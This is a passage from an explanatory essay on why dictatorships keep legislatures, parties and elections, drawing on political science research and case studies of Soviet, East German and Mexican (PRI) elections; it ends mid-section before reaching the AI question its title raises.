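# Why dictators keep legislatures, parties and elections, and whether a ruler with AI still would

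## What dictators keep, and why it is puzzling

A dictatorship, or autocracy, is a state whose citizens cannot in practice remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Most dictatorships nonetheless have a legislature, a ruling party and elections of some kind. Political scientists call these *nominally democratic institutions*. They have the same form as institutions in democracies, but they do not let voters decide who holds power. In some elections voters can only accept or reject a single approved candidate or list. In others opposition parties compete, but the government manipulates the rules, the media or the vote count so that they rarely win.

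These institutions are expensive and troublesome to run, and they carry risks. A parliament gives critics of the government a place to meet. A ruling party can become a rival's power base. An election brings out millions of people on a day that everybody knows in advance, and opponents of the government can learn from a bad result, or one that nobody believes, how many others share their discontent. Most dictators keep these institutions anyway, which is puzzling because a ruler who wanted only obedience could seemingly do without them.

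### How common the institutions are

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, averaged data on the world's authoritarian regimes over two periods, 1945 to 1989 and 1990 onwards. In both periods, 68 percent of regimes had a ruling party. The share with a legislature rose from 78 to 92 percent. The share that had held a multiparty election within the previous five years rose the most, from less than half to 69 percent.

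Other counts differ somewhat because they are based on different definitions of dictatorships and parties. In *Political Institutions under Dictatorship*, Gandhi (2008) found that the share of dictatorships with a legislature moved between 60 and 88 percent in the decades after the Second World War. Boix and Svolik (2009) place the low point in the mid-1970s, at a little under 60 percent. They also found that 80 to 90 percent of dictatorships between 1950 and 1990 had at least one political party. This is higher than the 68 percent figure, presumably because they count any party, not only a ruling one.

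*Authoritarianism and Elections during the Third Wave* (Seeberg 2013) covers nearly all countries from 1978 to 2008. In 1978, 65 percent of autocracies already held national elections, mostly without any opposition on the ballot. That share did not grow in the 1990s, but the share with multiparty elections did. It rose by one percentage point in the eleven years before 1989 and by 31 points in the eleven years after, and it stood at 55 percent by 1995. The end of the Cold War may therefore explain why so many rulers let opposition parties compete, but it cannot explain why most of them were already holding elections.

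A minority of dictators rule without legislatures, parties or elections. Idi Amin in Uganda and Augusto Pinochet in Chile banned legislatures and parties when they seized power, and Gandhi found that between 8 and 25 percent of dictatorships had a ban on parties in any given year. Seeberg found that elections were most common under civilian rulers, less common under military rulers and least common under monarchs. One likely reason is that monarchs already have a family through which to govern and settle the succession, and generals have an officer corps, while civilian rulers have to build a similar organisation.

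### Two threats to a ruler

Every dictator needs other people to command the troops, collect the taxes and run the provinces. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik calls a dictator's supporters the *ruling coalition* if they and the dictator together hold enough power to keep the regime going. In his terms, the problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the ruler's conflict with these allies, who may stage a coup, and the problem of authoritarian control is the ruler's conflict with the citizens outside the coalition, who may revolt.

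Regime insiders remove dictators far more often than popular uprisings do. Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

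Protests can still help bring down a ruler in what is counted as a coup, because a general may act after protests have shown that the ruler is weak. But an explanation of parties and parliaments that considers only citizens leaves out the insiders who most often bring dictators down.

Solving one of the two problems can also make the other worse. Soldiers strong enough to crush a revolt can remove the ruler, and once the ruler needs them, they can ask for money, autonomy and influence over policy. Svolik says this is why Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, Tunisia's president until 2011, kept his army small and poorly equipped.

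### Promises that nobody enforces

The obvious answer to both threats is to offer posts, money or some say over policy in return for loyalty. But a dictatorship has no independent authority, such as a high court, that could hold the ruler to this bargain, and either side may in the end resort to violence. A ruler in danger today can promise an ally a ministry for life, then dismiss or arrest the ally next year when the danger has passed. The ally can foresee this and so doubts the promise from the start. Political scientists call this the *commitment problem*: people don't believe a ruler's promise if nobody could punish the ruler for breaking it. The problem also hurts the ruler, who may be sincere and still be unable to win loyalty with promises.

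*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) explains a small model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which the members of a ruling group have different amounts of power. Any subgroup that outweighs the rest can eliminate them, and whoever is left divides the spoils. Suppose there are three members, with strengths 3, 4 and 5. Any two could eliminate the third, but no two will, because the stronger of the pair could then eliminate the weaker. Now add a fourth member with strength 10. This member outweighs any two of the others, so anyone who joined the strongest member in a purge would be eliminated next. The three weaker members, who have a combined strength of 12, therefore unite and eliminate the strongest. Acemoglu and colleagues see a parallel in the fate of Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief, whom the other members of the Politburo (the Communist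 Party's top committee) eliminated after Stalin's death. Beria could have promised to spare his partners, but in the model nobody can rely on such a promise, and only the balance of strength keeps the surviving three together.

Meng and colleagues use the commitment problem to distinguish power-sharing from a pure transfer of spoils, which people often lump together. In Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, citizens get lucrative public jobs and in return forgo political organisation. Meng and colleagues call this a pure transfer because nothing in the arrangement helps citizens if the ruler stops paying. They reserve *power-sharing* for deals that also shift some power to the other side, so that the ruler loses something by breaking them. Institutions can shift power, for instance when a legislature or party gives the other side some control over which policies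 come up for decision. Power can also shift through force, when an ally keeps command of troops. But where institutions are weak, a promise to respect them is no more believable than any other promise, and an ally with troops can use them to seize power as well as to defend a share of the spoils.

### What the ruler cannot find out

The ruler also does not know what citizens think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gave the standard account. People who oppose their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls *preference falsification*. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of pretending, and siding with the opposition becomes more rewarding as the opposition grows. People who loathe the government will oppose it openly when few others have, while those who mildly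 dislike it wait until many have. Each new opponent makes the step easier for the next, so a minor event can bring down a government that looked unshakeable.

The fall of the Shah of Iran in January 1979 is Kuran's main example. Sixteen months earlier, a CIA study had described Iran as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. After 1989, Kuran applied the same argument to Eastern Europe. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he wrote that East Europeans who suppressed their dislike of the regimes had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

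The fear that protects a ruler also keeps the ruler ignorant of what subjects think. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, illustrates this with the emperor Nero. Greek cities sent him every available prize for lyre playing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe also argues that the more power dictators have over their subjects, the less they know about what the subjects think and the more reason they have to be afraid, a problem known as the *dictator's dilemma*. The usual modern example is Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In December 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered, which visibly shocked him, and he was dead within four days.

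Whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows is less clear than the example suggests. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put it into a model in which neither the ruler nor the opposition can observe the ruler's popularity directly. Both see only a public signal, say a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular ruler gets them with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If *p* is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone has cheered, the chance afterwards is

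*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.1, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 87 percent. If *q* is 0.9 instead, cheering raises it only to about 43 percent, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

Repression also has a direct benefit, since a ruler whose security forces are already on the payroll can mobilise them easily. When repression is light, cheers are believable, the opposition does not challenge and the ruler faces no dilemma. When it is very heavy, cheers are no evidence of support, but mobilising takes so little extra effort that the ruler does it every time and survives. Intermediate repression is dangerous, but only for a ruler who was not very likely to be popular to begin with. Such a ruler sometimes trusts the cheers and leaves the forces unmobilised when the opposition, betting that the cheers are false, challenges and wins. More repression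 therefore makes a ruler less secure over only part of the range. In the model, the opposition's beliefs matter as much as the ruler's. If an election is competitive enough for people to take the result seriously, a win can persuade opponents not to challenge, even when fraud helped to produce it.

### From window dressing to explanations

Many scholars and officials used to see no puzzle, because they thought dictators kept these institutions only to look democratic to foreigners. Gandhi quotes a report by USAID, the American aid agency, on the communist regimes: "Elections were a sham. Parliaments had no real power." Organisations that promote democracy abroad were more hopeful. They thought that even a weak parliament teaches politicians and citizens to live with opposition, and so makes a better system more likely. Gandhi objects that neither view explains why rulers behave differently.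 The first implies that every dictator should have these institutions, since they impress foreigners without harming the ruler, while the second implies that none should, since they undermine him.

Her own explanation is that rulers co-opt potential opponents, giving them benefits, posts or some say over policy so that they refrain from a challenge. A legislature helps because groups can state their demands and strike deals there without the ruler seeming to give in to pressure. Rulers should therefore rely on it more when the opposition is strong or when they need people's cooperation to keep the economy going, and less when they have money from elsewhere. Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009) point out in *Elections Under Authoritarianism* that elections can also help, by splitting the opposition into insiders with something to lose and outsiders whom the rules keep off the ballot.

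Credible power-sharing addresses the commitment problem inside the ruling coalition. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that party members believe promises of future posts when the party really controls access to those posts and they expect it to last. Svolik, who developed a formal model of power-sharing with Boix, stresses that regular meetings under fixed rules let allies notice when the ruler is taking more than the agreed share. But allies must also be strong enough to resist him. In Svolik's view, China's rules of collective leadership bound Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, whose allies and rivals were evenly matched, but could not bind Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, because nobody could stand up to them.

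Elections may also give the ruler information. The results show which districts are loyal and which local officials are incompetent or disliked, and the ruler can direct money, promotions or punishment accordingly. This eases the problem that Kuran and Wintrobe described, to the extent that voters dare to show what they think.

Signalling means doing something in public that a weaker ruler would find hard to copy. On this account, an overwhelming majority at the polls shows ministers and generals that defecting is pointless. Some scholars hold that this works even when everybody knows about the fraud, because only a ruler with firm control of the country could organise fraud on that scale.

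The explanation that dictators hold elections to win foreign approval is closest to the old view that elections are window dressing. After 1989, Western governments and international lenders pressed for elections, and rulers who depended on their support had good reason to comply. Seeberg's figures fit this explanation for multiparty elections, but not for the many one-party elections of the 1970s.

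The last explanation, peaceful exit, applies to rulers in decline. A ruler who expects to lose power soon may prefer losing an election to facing a revolution or a coup, and rivals who can hope to win office by votes have less reason to take it by force.

These explanations are not simply a list from which a ruler can tick off several items. Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024), in *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*, who go on to join most of them in one model, show that scholars reached them from different and partly contradictory assumptions about how strong the ruler is and what the ruler knows:

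- Scholars who assume a ruler who is strong and knows it tend to arrive at signalling.
- Those who assume a ruler who is weak and knows it arrive at co-optation or power-sharing.
- If the ruler does not know, elections become a way of gathering information.
- If the ruler is weak and about to fall, they become a way out.

Some of the arguments also have gaps. An election that reveals discontent to the ruler also reveals it to everyone else, including people who might act on it. And if a ruler can look strong just by falsifying the count and declaring victory, it is hard to see what stops a weak ruler from doing the same.

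Gandhi and Lust-Okar warn that the benefit a ruler now gets from an institution need not be the reason it exists. Many dictatorships inherited elections and parliaments from colonial powers, and some rulers who introduced elections to please foreigners later found other uses for them. Gandhi and Lust-Okar add that much of what scholars believe about elections under dictatorship is based on a few countries, mainly Mexico, China and Egypt, each unusual in some way. Telling which explanation holds in a given country requires knowing whom the ruler had most reason to fear at the time, how strong the ruler was, and how much the ruler and everyone else knew about that strength.

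## The Soviet Union and East Germany: elections with a single list

From 1937 until the late 1980s, the Soviet Union held single-list elections, with only the approved candidate on the ballot. The communist governments that took power in Eastern Europe after the Second World War adopted versions of them. These elections are a hard case for any explanation of why dictators hold elections. A multiparty election can split the opposition or please a foreign lender, but Soviet voters had no choice of candidate and knew the result in advance. The authorities still worked very hard to get every adult to the polling station.

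### A Soviet election day

Before 1936, Soviet elections were indirect. Local meetings chose delegates, who chose further delegates, and people the regime considered class enemies could not vote. Stalin's constitution of 1936 introduced universal, direct elections to the Supreme Soviet, the national parliament. According to the Wilson Center's *Elections*, an article on what Soviet voters wrote on their ballots, the leadership prepared for contested elections for some time, then decided they were too dangerous. The first direct election was held in 1937. The Second World War interrupted elections, and Soviet citizens voted at regular intervals only from 1946.

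Before each election, the Communist Party, or an organisation under its control, chose one candidate to nominate for each seat. Ueno (1990) notes in *Electoral Reform and the 1st Congress of People's Deputies of the USSR* that some deputies neither lived nor worked in the constituencies that elected them, because Moscow did not have enough seats for all the leaders and famous intellectuals who lived there.

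The party then had to bring out the voters. According to Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya (2023), in *The long-term effects of voting for autocracy*, unpaid volunteers called agitators were each responsible for about 20 people, whom they visited at home, work or school. On election day the agitators could not go home until everyone on their list had voted, so they urged people to come early and called repeatedly on those who did not. Officials took ballot boxes to the sick and to people who refused to come. Voting was not compulsory, as White (2000) notes in *Russia, Elections, Democracy*, but it was hard to avoid when there were ballot boxes in hospitals, on long-distance trains and in polar observatories. To attract voters, some polling stations had buffets that sold food in times of shortage, and in Moscow the authorities put on thousands of shows and concerts.

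Each voter received a ballot paper with one name on it. White records a joke that compared this to God introducing Eve to Adam as the woman of his choice. Dropping the paper into the box unmarked, or even unread, counted as a vote in favour. To vote against the candidate, people had to cross out the name in a screened booth. Since nobody needed the booth to vote yes, anyone who went in attracted attention. Ueno says that one booth was often enough for a whole polling station, because most voters walked straight to the box. The law guaranteed a secret ballot, but officials had no need to violate it because they could see who used the booth.

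In the Supreme Soviet election of 1984, official turnout was 99.98 percent in Russia and 99.99 percent in each of the other fourteen republics. Many of the people counted had not voted in person. From the Brezhnev years onwards, more and more voters asked for a certificate that allowed them to vote elsewhere and then did not use it. Others gave their passports to a relative, a neighbour or the director of a student hostel, who voted for them illegally. Nobody knows how common this was. Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya cite one estimate in which electoral avoidance rose from 1.31 percent in 1962 to 4.16 percent in 1984, more than 200 times the official rate of non-voting that year. They also cite estimates that 30 to 40 percent of voters used the certificates to avoid voting in person.

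The risks of not voting had fallen by the later Brezhnev years. Under Stalin, people feared prison for not voting or for spoiling a ballot, and under Khrushchev they feared a black mark against their name. Among emigrants who had not voted in the later Brezhnev years, only about 3 percent reported any consequence, usually a boss or an electoral official checking up on them.

### East Germany's unified list

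East Germany had several parties, so its communists needed a way to keep the other parties in existence without letting them win. The communists had formed the Socialist Unity Party (SED) by absorbing the Social Democrats in the Soviet zone. Competitive regional elections in 1946 showed the SED that its support was limited. In *La construcción de un poder popular al uso*, which compares early elections in East Germany and Poland, Ramos Diez-Astrain (2023) describes what the party did next.

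At a meeting in March 1950 the Christian Democrats and the Liberals objected to running on a single list in the first parliamentary election. The authorities were already arresting members of both parties, and over those months they convicted hundreds of them, along with Social Democrats inside the SED. The parties put more compliant leaders in place of those who had objected, and in May they accepted the single list "unanimously". In August the police arrested Günther Stempel, the Liberals' general secretary, who had opposed the draft electoral law within his party.

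By then the parties had divided the seats. The SED took 25 percent, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals 15 percent each, and two smaller parties founded at the SED's instigation 7.5 percent each. The remaining 30 percent went to mass organisations such as the trade unions. Because the SED controlled these organisations, it had an absolute majority three months before anyone voted. Opposition politicians could still sit in parliament, but they owed their seats to the SED's agreement rather than to voters, so the seats gave them no independent power over the SED.

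The electoral law did not mention booths, although the regulations issued under it did. The law allowed voters to alter the ballot paper but left each polling station's board to decide when an altered paper became invalid. Officially, turnout in October 1950 was 98.53 percent, and 99.72 percent of the votes were for the list. Ramos Diez-Astrain found no documents that prove or disprove fraud in that count. According to reports by the Stasi, the East German secret police, most people voted in the morning and hardly used the booths. The Stasi also reported that the result had surprised the SED's leaders because so much opposition remained, and attributed the result largely to the design of the electoral system.

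### What the elections might have been for

By the 1960s, scholars largely agreed about what Soviet elections did for the regime. Gilison (1968), in *Soviet Elections as a Measure of Dissent*, listed the functions usually suggested: a ritual that affirmed the regime's legitimacy, a way of involving the masses in supporting it, a public honour for model citizens, and a "crushing display of unanimity" that isolated anyone tempted not to conform. He noted that both Soviet and Western writers had focused on the 99 percent who voted as expected. He studied the remaining one percent and proposed to treat their votes as a measure of dissent.

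East Germany's results cast doubt on the idea that unanimity was meant to signal strength, because a weak government should have had trouble producing it. The official list won 99.72 percent of votes in 1950, 99.46 percent in October 1954, the year after the uprising of June 1953, and 99.87 percent in 1958. The turnout operation is better evidence of strength, because a government that can send a volunteer to every household several times in one day has an organisation that few opponents could match.

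Unanimity may have mattered more because it hid opponents of the regime from one another. An opponent who watched all the neighbours drop unmarked ballots into the box could not tell how many of them felt the same way. Kuran described this public misrepresentation of private views as preference falsification, and elections repeated it every few years. They could have this effect even if nobody believed that 99 percent of people supported the party, as long as nobody knew the real figure.

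Ruling parties also used campaigns to get people working. In February 1950, before the East German parties had agreed on the list, the SED's Politburo drew up a campaign plan that combined political meetings with targets for industrial productivity and farm yields. Meetings in factories and villages were to pass resolutions of support. Three days before the vote, the party announced better food supplies. Ramos Diez-Astrain argues that the vote mattered less in practice than the months of activity leading up to it. It is hard to tell whether the campaign raised production, since the party would have pushed its economic plan without an election too.

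The evidence for a lasting effect on voting is better. Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya combined surveys of more than 40,000 people about Russian national elections between 1991 and 2018, and compared generations while controlling for age, sex, education and the particular election. People who first became eligible to vote between 1946 and 1966, when canvassing was most intense, had an 84 percent predicted probability of voting, compared with an average of 77 percent. The figure was 74 percent for those who came of age before regular elections began, and close to the average for those who came of age after 1966, even if their first election was one of the competitive ones of the 1990s.

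Soviet voters in 1950 and in 1980 had equally little choice, so the number of candidates cannot explain the difference between them. Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya suggest that canvassing explains it, along with the fact that the younger group could avoid the polling station more easily. This is plausible, but the generation that grew up during the war differed from later ones in many other ways, and the surveys rely on people to report whether they voted. The habit of voting also need not mean obedience, since these people kept voting in the 1990s, when they could vote against the government.

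These elections could seem ordinary to people who helped run them. Marina Sineokaya, a party member in Russia, organised canvassers and followed the count at her institute. She told Centropa, an oral history archive, that it had not occurred to her that they weren't electing anybody, although there was only one name on the ballot.

The idea that elections honoured model citizens is less convincing. A nomination was certainly a mark of favour, which explains why people wanted to be candidates, and Ramos Diez-Astrain adds that nominations let the party promote and replace second-tier officials. But the party could have handed out medals and posts without an election, so these benefits do little to explain why it needed everyone else to vote.

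Elections put pressure on officials because the party could judge them by the turnout they delivered. White says that constituency officials competed with each other for the highest figure. An official who could not bring out the voters would presumably also struggle with a harvest or a conscription drive. But officials could also meet the target by cheating. Anatoli Kraemer, who chaired an electoral board in Soviet Estonia, told Centropa that the party committee would telephone to say that the result was supposed to be 98 percent that day. He said that he never falsified a count himself but that it happened. The certificates for voting elsewhere probably suited officials for a similar reason, since an agitator no longer had to worry about a reluctant voter who was formally away. So the party could not easily tell efficient officials from dishonest ones.

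### The people who stayed away

If voting yes was automatic and using the booth was conspicuous, staying away was the easiest way to protest. But some nonvoters may just have been indifferent. Researchers could not ask people inside the Soviet Union why they had not voted, so they asked emigrants.

The Soviet Interview Project questioned 2,793 former Soviet citizens in 1983, most of whom had moved to the United States in 1979 or 1980. *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar 1984) presents its first results. Many emigrants feared for relatives still in the Soviet Union, so interviewers separated names from questionnaires on the spot and posted the names to an office in Canada. Nearly 80 percent of the people they approached agreed to take part.

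*Soviet Elections Revisited* (Karklins 1986) compared voters and non-voters in a large sample of recent Soviet emigrants. Non-voters were more interested in politics than voters, whereas in democracies they tend to be less interested. They were also more critical of the system and more likely to have engaged in other dissident behaviour. Non-voting was concentrated in Moscow and Leningrad and was associated with the post-Stalin generations. Karklins concluded that abstaining was often a political act, since the election offered dissenting citizens no other choice. The authorities informally tolerated it as long as people were discreet.

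In a chapter for Millar's volume, the political scientist William Zimmerman compared participation in elections across occupations. Former political leaders and senior professionals were the least inclined to vote, yet they were more likely than others to have worked on elections, as canvassers or members of electoral commissions. Zimmerman thought this work was a fairly easy way to meet one's obligations to the regime. Manual workers voted more reliably but took little part in campaigning. If this held for the Soviet Union as a whole, voting was least reliable among the educated elite, whom the regime relied on to run the country and stage the elections.

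It is uncertain whether it did hold. The emigrants were overwhelmingly Jewish, and they were better educated and far more urban than the Soviet population. People who were preparing to leave also had less reason to please the authorities, and the Soviet government did not let out people it did not want Western researchers to question. Zimmerman tried to allow for the decision to leave by looking separately at emigrants who had played no significant part in it, such as those who had followed a spouse or parent. In this group, senior professionals voted about as often as manual workers, and there were too few leaders and managers to draw a conclusion. His finding about the elite therefore rests on people who had chosen to go. Karklins's comparison is less affected by this problem, because both her voters and non-voters had emigrated, but her non-voters may still have been unusually political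 by Soviet standards.

### What the party learned from ballots, and from everything else

The party could learn almost nothing about its popularity from a result of 99 percent. The same is true of cheers under heavy repression in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues. Suppose the leaders thought there was a 40 percent chance that they were popular, and that even an unpopular government would get 99 percent of the vote in 95 elections out of 100. A result of 99 percent would raise that chance only to about 41 percent.

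But the party did read what voters wrote on their ballots. On 13 March 1967, the day after elections to the Supreme Soviet of Kazakhstan and to local councils, the party's regional committee in Alma-Ata sent the republic's leadership a top-secret report on these inscriptions. A researcher found it in Kazakhstan's presidential archive, and the Wilson Center published it in translation. The committee began by assuring the leadership that the overwhelming majority of the inscriptions were patriotic. It then listed hostile ones, most with the number of the polling station.

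One voter asked, "When are you going to stop playing at democracy?" Another wanted America to bomb the Soviet Union. A third, who signed as a worker at a motor depot, complained that the candidate had been appointed, not elected. He or she threatened a second revolution and told the party to stop building communism for its leaders. Another voter recommended listening to the BBC and Voice of America, and signed off with communist greetings.

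These remarks are franker than anything a Soviet newspaper could have printed, and they reached senior officials within a day. But they are poor evidence of public opinion, because they came only from people bold enough to write on a ballot, and local officials decided which remarks to pass on and how to describe the rest. Soviet leaders probably took little notice of the negative comments, since there were few of them and Alma-Ata was far from Moscow.

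Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya report that voters in the post-war elections also wrote requests on their ballots for solutions to local problems, and that by Khrushchev's time they were bargaining with the agitators in person. In both cases the part useful to the government was the complaint, which citizens could make without an election.

In *What the Party Wanted to Know*, Dimitrov (2014) argues that complaints, rather than elections, were the main channel through which communist governments learned what people thought of their rule. His evidence is from Bulgaria. In the 2000s, during repairs at the Central State Archive in Sofia, workers found about 2,000 files that researchers had believed lost, from the unit that had gathered information for the Communist Party's Central Committee. The files show that the leadership used citizens' complaints to find out where officials were failing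 to carry out policy, to track corruption and to judge how far people trusted the regime. A complaint gives a place, a problem and often a culprit, while an unmarked ballot gives none of these. Complaining at all also suggests some trust, because people who expect no help from the authorities presumably stop writing to them.

Dimitrov's later book, *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), extends the argument to China and, more briefly, to eight other cases. It distinguishes information that people give voluntarily, as in a complaint, from information that the state collects without their consent. Any dictatorship can set up a system to collect information without consent, but only some persuade people to volunteer what they know, which allows a government to deal with discontent before it becomes open. Communist governments were especially good at combining several sources: reports from party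 branches, the work of the security police, and articles that journalists wrote only for officials. This helped them last longer, although Bulgaria's communists lost power despite being well informed.

Gathering information is a weak explanation for single-list elections, because a party that has informers, branch reports and sacks of letters all year round learns little more from a few angry remarks on ballots every few years. The evidence better fits the explanations that elections keep citizens ignorant of each other's views and exercise the party's organisation. However, the Bulgarian evidence may not apply fully to the Soviet Union, and the Kazakh report is evidence that at least some Soviet officials thought ballots worth reading.

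### The elections of 1989

In 1989 voters or observers in three communist countries stopped behaving as their governments expected, starting with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted elections with more than one candidate. A new electoral law in 1988 changed the ballot and also required officials to provide enough booths and place the ballot box so that every voter passed through a booth on the way to it. This removed the main risk of voting no, because entering a booth no longer revealed anything about a voter's intentions.

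The reform was cautious. Of the 2,250 seats in the new Congress of People's Deputies, 750 went to the Communist Party, the trade unions and other official organisations, whose leading bodies chose the deputies themselves. Ueno suspects that one purpose was to protect national leaders who would have struggled to win a constituency. Of the other 1,500 seats, 399 still had only one candidate. Of 191 senior party secretaries who stood in the republics and regions, only 65 had an opponent.

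On 26 March 1989, voters defeated 25 of the 77 first secretaries who headed regional party committees in Russia outside the city of Moscow. Iurii Solov'ev, the party chief in Leningrad and a candidate member of the Politburo, also lost. Even unopposed candidates could lose, because they needed more than half of the votes cast and people could cross out the only name. In 198 constituencies the authorities had to hold the whole election again. Turnout fell from almost 100 percent five years earlier to 87 percent in Russia and 72 percent in Armenia.

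The new booths do not fully explain the results. By 1989 people were also less afraid and could read criticism of the party in the press, and many had a real alternative on the ballot. But the results show that the earlier figures were a poor measure of support. Officials who had won 99 percent under the old rules had no way of knowing that they would lose under the new ones, and many evidently did not expect to.

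East Germany's leaders kept the single list, but they were caught falsifying the count. *Never enough electoral fraud*, an account on a website about the revolution of 1989, describes how opposition activists prepared for weeks to observe the vote count in the local elections of 7 May. They made spot checks at polling stations, compared their numbers with the official results and proved that the authorities had altered the figures. Many East Germans had suspected fraud for years, but evidence that people can show each other is harder for a government to withstand than private suspicion. The activists did not need seats to hurt the government, because the fraud became one of the grievances behind the protests that brought it down that autumn.

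Poland went further than either. Its voters already had some practice in choosing between candidates, since in 1957, shortly after a political crisis, the government had offered them 723 candidates for 459 seats, all on one official list. In June 1989 the government let Solidarity, the independent trade union movement, compete for 35 percent of the seats in the lower house and all 100 seats in a new Senate. Solidarity won all of those lower-house seats and 99 of the Senate seats. The government also ran 35 prominent figures unopposed on a national list, but voters crossed out so many names that only two received the required half of the votes. By September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity.

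A few communist states still hold elections with only as many candidates as seats. North Korea has long reported turnout and approval close to 100 percent. In Cuba's 2023 election, 470 candidates stood for the 470 seats in the National Assembly and all won. But about a quarter of the electorate did not vote, and the government published that figure.

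## Mexico under the PRI: a ruling party that made promises credible

Unlike Soviet voters, Mexicans could choose between parties, but the same party won every presidential election from 1929 until 2000. It began as the National Revolutionary Party and became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in 1946. It held power for 71 years, compared with 72 for the Soviet Communist Party. From 1934, each president held enormous powers for a single six-year term and then left office for good, while many other dictatorships have failed to arrange even one peaceful succession.

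### From generals to a party

Mexico had few orderly successions before 1929. In the first four decades after independence in 1821, it had more than 50 presidents, about one every nine months. Porfirio Díaz later held power for over thirty years, until a revolution that began in protest at his repeated re-election drove him out in 1911. The generals who won the revolution then fought each other.

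Most of their later revolts were about who should be the next president (Boix and Svolik, *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, 2009). In 1920 an insurrection toppled President Venustiano Carranza, who had backed a civilian as his successor. In 1923 about half the army joined a revolt because President Álvaro Obregón had chosen Plutarco Elías Calles to succeed him. In 1927 a coup meant to stop Obregón from returning to the presidency failed. The 1917 constitution forbade re-election, but Obregón had changed it so that he could be re-elected. An assassin killed him in 1928.

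Calles responded by ruling out his own re-election and barring the top generals from running. He then brought the revolutionary leaders, local bosses and regional parties into a single national party, which held its founding convention in March 1929. About a quarter of the army rose against him, but he easily crushed the revolt, which was the last in Mexican politics.

According to Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), the politicians who founded the party meant it to prevent personal dictatorship. They agreed to share the rewards of power among themselves and to let no one take everything. Lázaro Cárdenas, president from 1934 to 1940, turned this alliance of political bosses into a mass party by enrolling workers and peasants in large confederations and giving them land reform and social legislation.

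Presidents appointed their cabinets and picked their successors, although the successor had to be acceptable to the party bureaucracy, the unions and the state governments. Presidents could not build a following that lasted beyond their term. Every six years a new president distributed posts again, and a politician who had received nothing from one president could hope for a post from the next.

### Why insiders waited their turn

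A dictator's promises are hard to believe because nobody can punish the dictator for breaking them. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni uses a small game to show that paying off rivals does not solve this problem. A potential rival first decides whether to build a subversive organisation, for example by recruiting officers. The ruler then decides whether to pay him, and the rival decides whether to rebel.

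A rival who has built no organisation is harmless, so the ruler does better by giving him nothing. Because his loyalty goes unrewarded, the rival has a reason to stop being loyal. But paying a rival who has an organisation doesn't buy his loyalty. Let *O* be the value of ruling the country, *f* the fraction of it that his organisation already gives him, *v* the chance that a rebellion succeeds, *r* the cost of rebelling and *t* the ruler's payment. Leaving aside what the organisation cost him to build, the rival gets *fO* + *t* if he stays quiet and expects *vO* + *t* − *r* if he rebels. Since *t* is in both sums, it doesn't affect his choice, and a strong enough rival takes the money and rebels anyway.

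A party can change this by delaying rewards and giving them only to people who are still loyal. In Magaloni's account, a party member may get nothing at first, but he has some chance of being nominated to a minor office later, and each office leads to a better one. He stays loyal as long as he expects more from this career than from a conspiracy. So the party, not the ruler alone, must control the posts and look likely to last. The ruler can still purge a few people who become too powerful, but if he purges too many, nobody will trust the promise of a career.

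Junior officials are fairly easy to satisfy this way. Ministers and generals are more dangerous because they could take the presidency by force. In Mexico they had a reason to wait, since the office fell vacant every six years and one of them would probably get it. The single term also made the presidency less worth seizing, because its holder would soon have to give it up.

Magaloni does not claim to explain how a party comes to control the posts. This leaves a gap, because a ruler's promise to leave nominations to the party is itself a promise he could break. Her answer for Mexico depends on the murder of Obregón, which gave politicians a shared understanding that they should resist together if a president tried to stay on. A ban on re-election suits this purpose because everyone can see when a president runs again, whereas politicians may argue for years over whether he has given their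 faction its fair share of posts.

Elections were also part of the bargain, because a disappointed insider in Mexico could leave the party and run against the official candidate. Where only one party is legal, he must plot a coup or accept defeat. Magaloni sees multiparty elections as a contract between the ruler and his own party, in which the threat of a damaging split forces the ruler to offer the factions more. Elections also gave senior politicians a reason to build up unions and farmers' organisations, whose votes they could use in bargaining.

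Insiders did use this way out. In *Equilibrium Party Hegemony*, a chapter of her 2006 book, Magaloni lists the four most important splits. Juan Andreu Almazán led the first, in 1940, and Ezequiel Padilla the second, six years later. Miguel Henríquez Guzmán broke away in 1952, and Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas did so before the 1988 election. Each time, prominent politicians had objected to the party's choice of presidential candidate, the same grievance over which generals had raised troops in the 1920s. Being able to leave strengthens insiders against the ruler, but it can also weaken the regime. In Magaloni's worldwide comparison, single-party dictatorships lasted longer than those in which a dominant party allowed others to compete.

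### What a council lets allies see

Boix and Svolik start from a different problem. Allies may not know whether the ruler has cheated them, because only the ruler knows how much there is to share. The following numbers illustrate this but leave out much of their model.

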